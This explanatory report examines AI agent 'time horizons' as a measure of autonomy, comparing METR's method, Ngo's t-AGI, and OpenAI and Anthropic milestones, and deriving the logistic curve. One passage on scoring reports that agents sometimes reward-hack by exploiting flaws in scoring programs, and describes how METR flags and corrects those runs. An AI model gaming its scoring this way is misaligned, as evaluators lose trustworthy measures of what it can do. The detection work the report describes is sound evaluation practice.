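# Task length as a measure of AI agent autonomy levels

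## What autonomy levels are and how task length became a way to set them

An autonomy level is a named step on a scale that ranks AI systems by how independently they work. Engineers have long had such a scale for self-driving cars, but none is generally accepted for AI agents, which are programs that take many actions in a row toward a goal. One candidate ranks agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Agents move up this scale from minutes to hours, days, weeks and months.

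The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and posts its results on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the commonly quoted figure was 16 hours. This is a 50% time horizon, which means METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 16 hours. METR calculates it from a fixed collection of test tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

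Mythos Preview's 16-hour figure equals two working days, but calling it a day-level autonomous agent would leave unclear what a buyer could count on. The label could mean that the agent runs for a day without anyone checking on it, that it completes a day's worth of work however long it takes, or that it can stand in for an employee for a day, whatever the employee does. The newsletter Faster, Please! came close to using such a label in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, which announced a new "autonomy record". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the broadest of these readings. He pointed out that the 16-hour figure is no evidence that the model can do most of what people do in 16 hours, and gave a two-hour task as a counterexample, watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

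### Model, harness and agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. A model such as GPT-5 takes in text and returns text, but it can't open files or run programs itself. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, keeps notes for later steps, retries after errors, and repeats this process until the agent finishes the work or the budget runs out.

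*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, draws the line a little differently. It defines the agent as the model plus the way its outputs become actions, and the harness as what surrounds the agent. The survey also gives the best reason to keep the parts separate, which is that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. METR also assumes this, so before it scores a model, it tries the model on a small practice set and picks a suitable harness. An autonomy level therefore belongs to an agent, and a developer may be able to raise it by rewriting the harness without changing the model.

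Outside the testing world, people use "agent" more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions already include some independence, so calling an agent "autonomous" adds little without saying how autonomous it is. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one of five properties that make a system more or less of an agent. Two of the others are the pursuit of goals and temporal coherence, which means that memory, context and intent stay consistent over time. Long tasks strain those two properties as well, so an agent could get better at long tasks while needing just as much guidance on short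 ones.

### What people want levels for

Vendors want a short description of a product, and customers could benefit from one. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues, whose participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go in carrying it out.

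A company that deploys agents needs levels for a different purpose, to set permissions. For example, agents at one level may propose changes to its code, and agents at the next may make changes without review. Safety policies can require a developer to add monitoring or delay a release when its system reaches a certain level. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk.

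Task length has been most successful in forecasting. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a typical use. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12 hours literally.

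These uses tolerate very different amounts of error. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 post that introduced the measure, METR noted that a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would shift the predicted arrival of a capability by only around two years. The shift is that small because the task length agents can handle doubles about every seven months, and a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. A forecaster can accept that error, but someone deciding whether an agent may access the payroll system cannot, because it is the difference between a task that takes a working day and one that takes 48 minutes.

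People also start using levels before they have settled what the levels mean. Anthropic publishes a chart of its own research work by numbered "automation levels", with level 5 still at zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found it a bit unclear what level 5 would look like. He read it as full autonomy on single tasks, which is far short of an AI that builds its own successor, but the chart had already prompted speculation about an intelligence explosion.

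### Ranking by the human's role and ranking by accomplishment

Some autonomy scales rank a system by the role left to the human. At the low levels of driving automation, a person steers or watches the road throughout. At higher levels the car drives itself under certain conditions, and at the top level it drives itself everywhere. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang have proposed five roles for the user, from operator to observer. The developer or user largely sets the level on a role-based scale by choosing which steps need approval, so an outsider can often find it by reading the settings, without testing the agent's ability. But a crude agent that sorts incoming mail would also rank high on such a scale, because it may run for months with nobody watching.

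Other scales rank an agent by what it can accomplish, so its level has to be measured. A tester sets tasks, counts successes, and places the agent according to the hardest work it completes. METR's time horizon suits this kind of scale. So does Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", an older idea that METR names as similar, which also grades AI by the time people need for a task. A capability-based scale would correctly put the mail sorter near the bottom, but it would give the same high rank to a strong agent that works alone all night and to an identical one whose user approves every command.

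Both kinds of scale are called autonomy scales, which causes much of the trouble with a label like "day-level autonomous agent". "Day-level" comes from a test of what an agent can accomplish, but most people will take "autonomous" to describe the human's role.

### Why task length appealed

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that for years, people usually compared models by their exam scores. Most exams cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything, and the exam can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Scores on different exams also can't be converted into each other. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet built a benchmark hard enough to challenge those systems.

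Human working time avoids this by putting every test item on one scale, whichever test it came from. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists task lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an increase by a factor of 1,440, which no percentage score could show. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the framework is the most useful one for making benchmark results intuitive. Most people can picture an afternoon's work more easily than they can interpret a score of 62% on an exam they have never seen.

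METR's more substantive reason for using task length was that agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string many actions together than because they lacked the knowledge for any single step. That would explain why, by early 2025, models were beating experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the fairly low-skill work of a remote executive assistant. If METR was right, task length came close to measuring the ability they lacked. The data were consistent with this, as the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours.

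Task length has no upper limit, but measuring it still requires tasks of every length, so its advantage over ordinary exams is smaller than it looks. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper bound on its ability, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR came to label all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026 it published new results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human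 Work*, relays a report that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks of about a working week. This is third-hand, but it means the 16-hour figure from May is no longer the frontier. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

None of this stopped people from using the chart. Witkin, who thinks the benchmark tells us almost nothing, notes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's own staff have been more reserved. Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people read too much into the graph in several ways.

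### Task length, run time and intervention interval

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, and misunderstanding what the hours measure is the most common misreading. Suppose a company wants its customer records moved into a new database. A skilled engineer would need eight hours, so the task length is eight hours. An agent does the job in 40 minutes, stopping after 10 minutes and again after 25 because a person has to approve the next step.

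The task length, which is the working time a skilled human would need regardless of what the agent does, is eight hours. The run time, which is the clock time the agent spends, is 40 minutes. The intervention interval is the time an agent works between human checks, corrections or approvals, and in this job the agent works for stretches of 10, 15 and 15 minutes. Faster chips would shorten the run time but not the task length. If the company dropped both approvals, the agent would work for 40 minutes at a stretch, but it would be no more capable.

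METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split among several people, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

People often confuse these quantities. Faster, Please! described METR as testing how long AI systems can autonomously handle difficult work. Chen and colleagues, who are otherwise careful about terms, offer "autonomy time" as another name for the time horizon. METR contributed to the confusion with a 2025 post that looked ahead to systems "capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects", but has since tried to correct it. In the FAQ on its results page, METR says that the horizon is not the time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026) lists this point first in a note on the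 measure's limits, explaining that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

Company reports can give both task lengths and run times in hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its coding agents' work by task length, using bands of estimated human effort such as two to four hours and four to eight. OpenAI also measures run time in "agent workdays". According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an agent workday is eight hours of continuous running by an AI, and the daily number per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7. The daily number can exceed one because researchers run several agents at once, and by mid-October most had at least four going at the same time.

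Anthropic measured something close to the intervention interval in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It analysed millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent Claude Code, to see how long a "turn" lasts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a company study of the same product, defines a turn as a run of consecutive actions bounded by human input. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted around 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes, according to a passage reproduced by Ftrain, while METR's horizon for the best model at the time was nearly five hours. Anthropic warned against comparing the two directly, because METR measures the difficulty of a task in an idealised test with no human present, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

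So a manager who hears "day-level" and concludes that the agent can be left alone for a day has confused the length of a task with the time between human interventions. Agents in METR's tests do work "autonomously" in that nobody helps them, but this is as true of the two-minute tasks as of the 16-hour ones. The work gets harder as the tasks get longer, but the human's role stays the same, so a scale based on that role would put all the tasks on a single level. In its note, METR imagined an AI with a three-year horizon and asked whether it could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the job with no feedback at all. METR's tasks at the time included no back-and-forth with a human, and it concluded that the question had no right answer.

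## Schemes that rank AI systems by task length, and the argument they share

Several people and companies have included durations in named levels or milestones for AI. These durations refer to different people's working time, or in one case to the AI's own running time, and most come without a success rate or a test. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published the most detailed scheme, t-AGI, about two years before METR had measured anything on a similar scale.

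### Ngo's t-AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Ngo thought it was becoming less useful to treat AGI as something a system either is or isn't. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he proposed calling a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it "beats most human experts ...". He gave examples for six values of t.

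| Human time t | Tasks on which a t-AGI would have to beat the experts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | Answering trivia, naming the objects in a picture, spotting an ungrammatical sentence |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring a photo in an editor |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
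| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing an app, running an experiment, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo stopped at a year because he thought longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always split into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. One commenter disagreed, because learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes people longer than a year. If an AI couldn't learn new professions, each one that arose would leave work for humans.

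The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo set aside how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work at once, so t measures the length of the task. He expected task length to matter because staying coherent over a long period is hard, even for people. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

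METR's 50% horizon is a much narrower measure, because it covers mostly technical work. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon doesn't show that it is a two-day AGI in Ngo's sense, or even a one-hour AGI, which would have to beat experts at most tasks in white-collar jobs.

Success also means something different on the two scales. Each METR task has a pass mark, and the task's length is how long a person needs to reach it. Ngo gives experts a fixed time t, and the AI must do better than most of them. An agent could pass METR's tests with work that any competent professional would match and still not meet Ngo's standard. One commenter read Ngo's two uses of "most" as two 50% thresholds, one for tasks and one for experts. METR's 50% is the chance that the agent passes a task of a given length, which differs from both.

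Ngo offered no test for t-AGI, so his own ratings of AI systems were judgements. A test would need a fair sample of all cognitive tasks and experts in each one. In 2023 he considered existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, asked him how long it would take AI to act coherently over several days. Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which gave six or seven years. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AIs that could do half-hour tasks would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo's guess looks better so far, because METR's figures reached two working days after about three years, though they cover only technical work and use an easier standard than Ngo's.

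### Whether short tasks add up to a month of work

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that some month-long work can't be split into short tasks, because the worker spends the month building concepts. Byrnes had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two, he had a large set of interconnected ideas that applied to almost nothing but this device. If someone suggested a laser with a lower peak power, he could immediately list the consequences, even if the question had never come up before. A thousand one-hour tasks, each started from scratch, wouldn't have given him the same understanding.

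Ngo replied that his framework covers this case, because spending a month on original lidar research is a one-month task and so requires a one-month AGI. Byrnes answered that what the person does during the month is what matters. Summarizing a 10,000-page book is also a one-month task, and he expected AI to manage that soon, but he thought original lidar research would always be beyond language models.

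Ngo disputed the example, since an expert with a month for the summary would also explore a rich set of concepts, and AI would take much longer to match that. But he agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible for AI at once. He predicted only that they would become possible closer together than people would expect without his framework. This is a much weaker claim than the definition suggests. If AI masters some one-month tasks several years before others, "month-level" will poorly describe any system built in between.

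### Days and years as milestones

In July 2024 OpenAI presented its employees with a five-stage scale of progress toward AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, and quotes OpenAI's short definition of agents, "systems that can take actions". That definition gives no duration, but Bloomberg's account, republished by TechCentral, describes agents as systems that can "spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf".

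The days here are the AI's run time. An agent that finished a week of human work in an hour would not obviously qualify, while one that checked an airline's prices every few minutes for days might. Neither article includes a success rate or a test for the stage, and the scale was still a work in progress.

OpenAI's more recent milestone does use human time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had done so. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human ...", including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days".

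The definition doesn't specify whether the intern completes most tasks of that length or only some. OpenAI relies on its own measurements but gives no pass mark for them. In its data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but it means the milestone is not a level of independence. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, doesn't include a task length.

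The AI Futures Project has used far longer durations. To forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, its forecasters estimated the time horizon such a system would have. They define the Automated Coder's arrival as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By METR's convention of 167 working hours per month, that is a cut from about 6,000 hours to about 2,000. If horizons double every four months, as he then assumed, the cut alone moves the forecast arrival about six months earlier.

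A forecaster changed the required duration by a factor of three after seeing a model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. By August the AI Futures Project was unsure which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because its forecasters are less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would bring than about its horizon.

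METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, extends the trend to a milestone of its own, a one-month horizon (167 working hours). METR dates this milestone to 2030 by a straight extrapolation of the long-run trend.

### Hours as a safety checkpoint

Anthropic went further than these forecasts by attaching consequences to a task length. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models improve, included a checkpoint for autonomy that a model would reach when it could "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". Anthropic would then aim to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, and would publish an update. It would also start testing for a more serious threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an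 entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic considered that threshold ruled out for any model that fell short of the checkpoint.

Anthropic described its tests for the checkpoint when it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The main test used 42 problems estimated to take more than an hour each, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. A model passed if its success rate averaged above 50% over ten runs. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems (40%) and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4 (37%), so neither passed.

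In another test, the models had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and the pass mark was success in only 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed. Anthropic then declared that the test was saturated and could no longer rule out the capability.

Neither pass mark quite measures what Anthropic wanted to know. Anthropic explained the 50% mark by saying that a model at the checkpoint would "reliably complete a majority" of tasks that take its entry-level engineers two to eight hours. But a model that solved each of the 42 problems in six runs out of ten would pass with 60% without solving any of them reliably. Some of the problems may also take less than two hours.

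METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in the middle of Anthropic's range. When 18 technical staff tried the model on their own research, none thought it had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic reports that users found it excellent at well-specified tasks but lacking the grasp of overall goals that human employees have. Anthropic meant the checkpoint as an early warning, so this result doesn't count against it, but it shows that a model with a horizon of several hours can still be far from able to do a person's job.

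The checkpoint is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no task hours in its threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Dropping the hours has not made the threshold easier to apply, since Anthropic concedes that the new one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

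### How the schemes compare

| Scheme and date | Duration | Whose time | Success required | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ngo's t-AGI, 2023 | Any; examples run from 1 second to 1 year | Human experts (task length) | Better than most experts on most cognitive tasks | None |
| OpenAI's "agents" stage, July 2024, in TechCentral | Several days | The AI system (run time) | None given | None given |
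| Anthropic's checkpoint, May 2025 wording, no longer in force | 2–8 hours | Entry-level engineers at Anthropic (task length) | Over 50% in one test, 20% in another | Yes, but partly with tasks that may be shorter |
| METR's one-month milestone, 2025 | 167 working hours | Skilled professionals (task length) | 50% | METR's suite, which is unreliable at this length |
| AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, April 2026 | 1 year, previously 3 years | Skilled professionals (task length) | 80% | METR's suite, which is unreliable at this length |
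| OpenAI's research intern, September 2026 | A few days | Skilled researchers (task length) | None given | Internal measurements without a stated pass mark |

Even the schemes based on task length measure it against different people. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Anthropic's checkpoint used the time a junior engineer at the company would need. So the same bug could be a two-hour task on one scale and a three-hour task on the other.

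### The argument in six premises

None of these schemes comes with a full explanation of why a duration should stand for a degree of autonomy. To get from a measured horizon to a label such as "day-level autonomous agent", a person has to accept six premises:

1. Human working time orders tasks by their difficulty for AI. If people need longer for one task than for another, agents usually fail at it more often.
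2. The chosen success rate amounts to doing the task reliably. With a 50% horizon, this means that an agent that succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks counts as able to do 16-hour tasks.
3. The figure describes the agent and not merely the test. Another sensible task suite would give roughly the same number.
4. One figure covers the agent's work. An agent with a day-long horizon in software has a similar one in accounting or law.
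5. An agent able to finish a task of length t can work independently on such tasks.
6. The boundaries between levels mark real differences. An agent that moves from day-level to week-level becomes useful, or dangerous, in a way it wasn't before.

Ranking agents by their software ability alone requires only that the time humans take on a task tracks its difficulty and that the test suite doesn't favour one agent over another. Reliability, breadth and independence begin to matter when the ranking is used to make claims about how people can use the agent.

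Some of the schemes also avoid parts of the argument. Ngo requires breadth, so a system that is strong only in software doesn't qualify. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, so the milestone involves no claim of independence. Anthropic drew its main conclusion from failure, reasoning that a model that can't do a few hours of software work can't replace a researcher. That inference holds even if success on the same tasks would prove neither reliability nor independence. Inferring autonomy from success is much harder to justify, and a label like "day-level autonomous agent" depends on that inference.

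### The strongest case for the argument

The time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to its difficulty, because a longer task usually has more steps at which an agent can go wrong. Ngo's points about coherence and training explain why language models in particular should struggle with length. The data fit this, since success falls as tasks get longer. Task lengths in the original suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, and METR argues that with such a wide range, even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the measured rate of progress.

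There is also some evidence that the trend is more than a product of METR's particular tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports three additional experiments with somewhat more realistic tasks. It found little sign of slower progress on them, though it could not rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. When the AI Futures Project predicted the arrival of the Automated Coder separately from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, the dates were surprisingly close, which would be an odd coincidence if horizons reflected only the quirks of a test suite. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

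METR's researchers also found that horizons differ by a large factor between fields. A defender can accept this and name the field in the label, as in "day-level in software engineering". The label then covers less work, but it no longer depends on one horizon holding for every field.

The 50% success rate is less of a problem if people interpret the horizon conservatively. Agents do better on shorter tasks, so one that completes half of all month-long tasks should be far more dependable on day-long tasks. A company could therefore set an agent's level well below its 50% horizon.

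The boundaries between levels can be useful without being sharp. People already assign work by the day, the week and the month, and an employee who can take on a week's assignment needs less of a manager's time than one who needs new instructions every morning. If the same is true of agents, one person could supervise more week-level agents than day-level ones.

Independence is the hardest premise to defend, but the test conditions offer some support for it. METR's agents get no help, so one that completes a 16-hour task has made every intermediate decision and recovered from its own mistakes. An agent that needed a correction after every hour's worth of work would fail nearly all such tasks. A long horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can do this kind of work without help, at least in the runs that succeed.

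## How a 50% time horizon is calculated

METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks and how often the agent succeeds at the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because this is an estimate from results on many tasks, the suite need not contain a task of that length.

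### Assembling the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an original suite of 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 because early models such as GPT-2 could not do any of the longer tasks. These 66 are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names.

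In a nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts one data format into another, working out the rules from example files in both. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it is given a working program that tests trading strategies on past data and has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions. METR considers an hour roughly the shortest length at which a task could be a paid project in its own right.

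Each task comes with instructions, any files the work requires, and a program that scores the result. METR checked that at least one person could complete each task from the instructions.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. If it did, an agent that almost never fails at the short problems would appear to have an enormous horizon. The rule also excludes a search through ten million words of text, because many copies of the agent could share the work. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Applying the rule requires judgement, because METR excludes only work that people can split "trivially", and most large projects can be split with some effort.

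### Timing people

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and computing environment as the agents. It records their screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that take under a minute in a special web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much to time a two-second task accurately.

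The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because human times tend to differ by factors (one person takes twice as long as another) and because it predicts agents' results better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the measured times about 25% longer.

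METR uses an estimate for tasks that have no usable human time, as it did for 21 tasks in the original suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with an expert's value at 29%.

For the RE-Bench problems, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR then used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for the agents.

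### Running and scoring the agent

METR starts six independent runs of the agent on each task, though it used about eight for the original paper. Each run continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text it can process.

METR then looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Keyword searches and language models flag some suspicious runs, and staff flag others. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the limit on text didn't cut the agent off too early. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

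METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks whose scoring programs give partial credit, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. When METR counted partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. METR thinks partial credit overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks on a set of tasks is easier than matching human performance on half of the attempts.

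### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length and a success rate for each task. It assumes that the agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, both in the same unit, such as minutes. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. It is positive for shorter tasks and negative for longer ones. The slope β determines how much each doubling changes the chance of success. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero, so exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is one half for any value of β.

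METR's version of the formula uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 1.44 times larger but gives the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, as this section does, which is convenient because β then measures the effect of each doubling in task length.

METR knows the task lengths and the agent's results, so it has to find only h and β. It uses logistic regression, which chooses the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. As Lee points out, the suite must include tasks the agent fails, because otherwise any sufficiently large h would fit the data.

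Some tasks are very similar, such as making a small crossword and making a slightly bigger one. METR groups these tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 crosswords therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which keeps an agent that is good at crosswords from getting too much credit.

The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to relate a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. Statisticians using that theory usually infer a question's difficulty from how test-takers perform on it, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty in advance by how long it takes humans. METR can therefore express an agent's ability in hours, and testing a new agent doesn't change the horizons of earlier ones.

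### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

These two numbers determine the whole curve. For the chance of success to be 80%, the exponential term must equal one quarter, because 1 / (1 + ¼) is 0.8. That happens when β times the number of doublings equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405.

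The formula now gives a predicted chance of success for any task length. For example, an eight-hour (480-minute) task is 0.73 doublings beyond the horizon, which gives a 43% chance of success. The middle column of the table shows values calculated from the published figures. The right-hand column shows values for an imaginary agent with the same 50% horizon but a much steeper curve.

| Task length | Opus 4.5, β ≈ 0.41 | Imaginary agent, β = 2 |
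| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 99% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.2% |

For the imaginary agent, the horizon is close to a limit. It hardly ever fails at tasks of up to an hour and hardly ever succeeds at those that take two days or more. Opus 4.5's predicted success rate declines much more gradually. It is predicted to fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks and to complete more than one in five tasks that would take a person a working week. Each doubling of task length reduces its odds of success by only about a third. Its horizon of 289 minutes is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, the level METR chose to report, rather than a boundary between the work it can and can't do.

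The prediction for 40 hours also goes beyond the data, since the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. It assumes that the curve continues in the same way, which METR hasn't tested.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarizes the measure as "based on the longest task that the model can complete", although it then describes the logistic fit correctly. That summary would be roughly right for the imaginary agent, but it is misleading for Opus 4.5, which completes some tasks much longer than its horizon and fails some much shorter ones.

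The curve also averages over tasks that take people the same time but may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on around a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.5 may likewise pass some eight-hour tasks every time and always fail others, so its 43% chance at eight hours isn't necessarily its chance on any particular task of that length.

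### How well the curve fits

A logistic curve with two parameters assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve for the relation between human time and difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results better on data held back from the fit.

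Failures on very short tasks can distort the 50% horizon. Models sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial for them, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. A few of them can therefore make the fitted curve much flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR (2026) showed this in March by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

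The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure isn't an independent check on the 50% one. METR explains that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the whole curve. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models' and concluded that the model mainly excels at longer tasks. That may be true, but the 80% figure is weak evidence that the model hadn't improved on short tasks.

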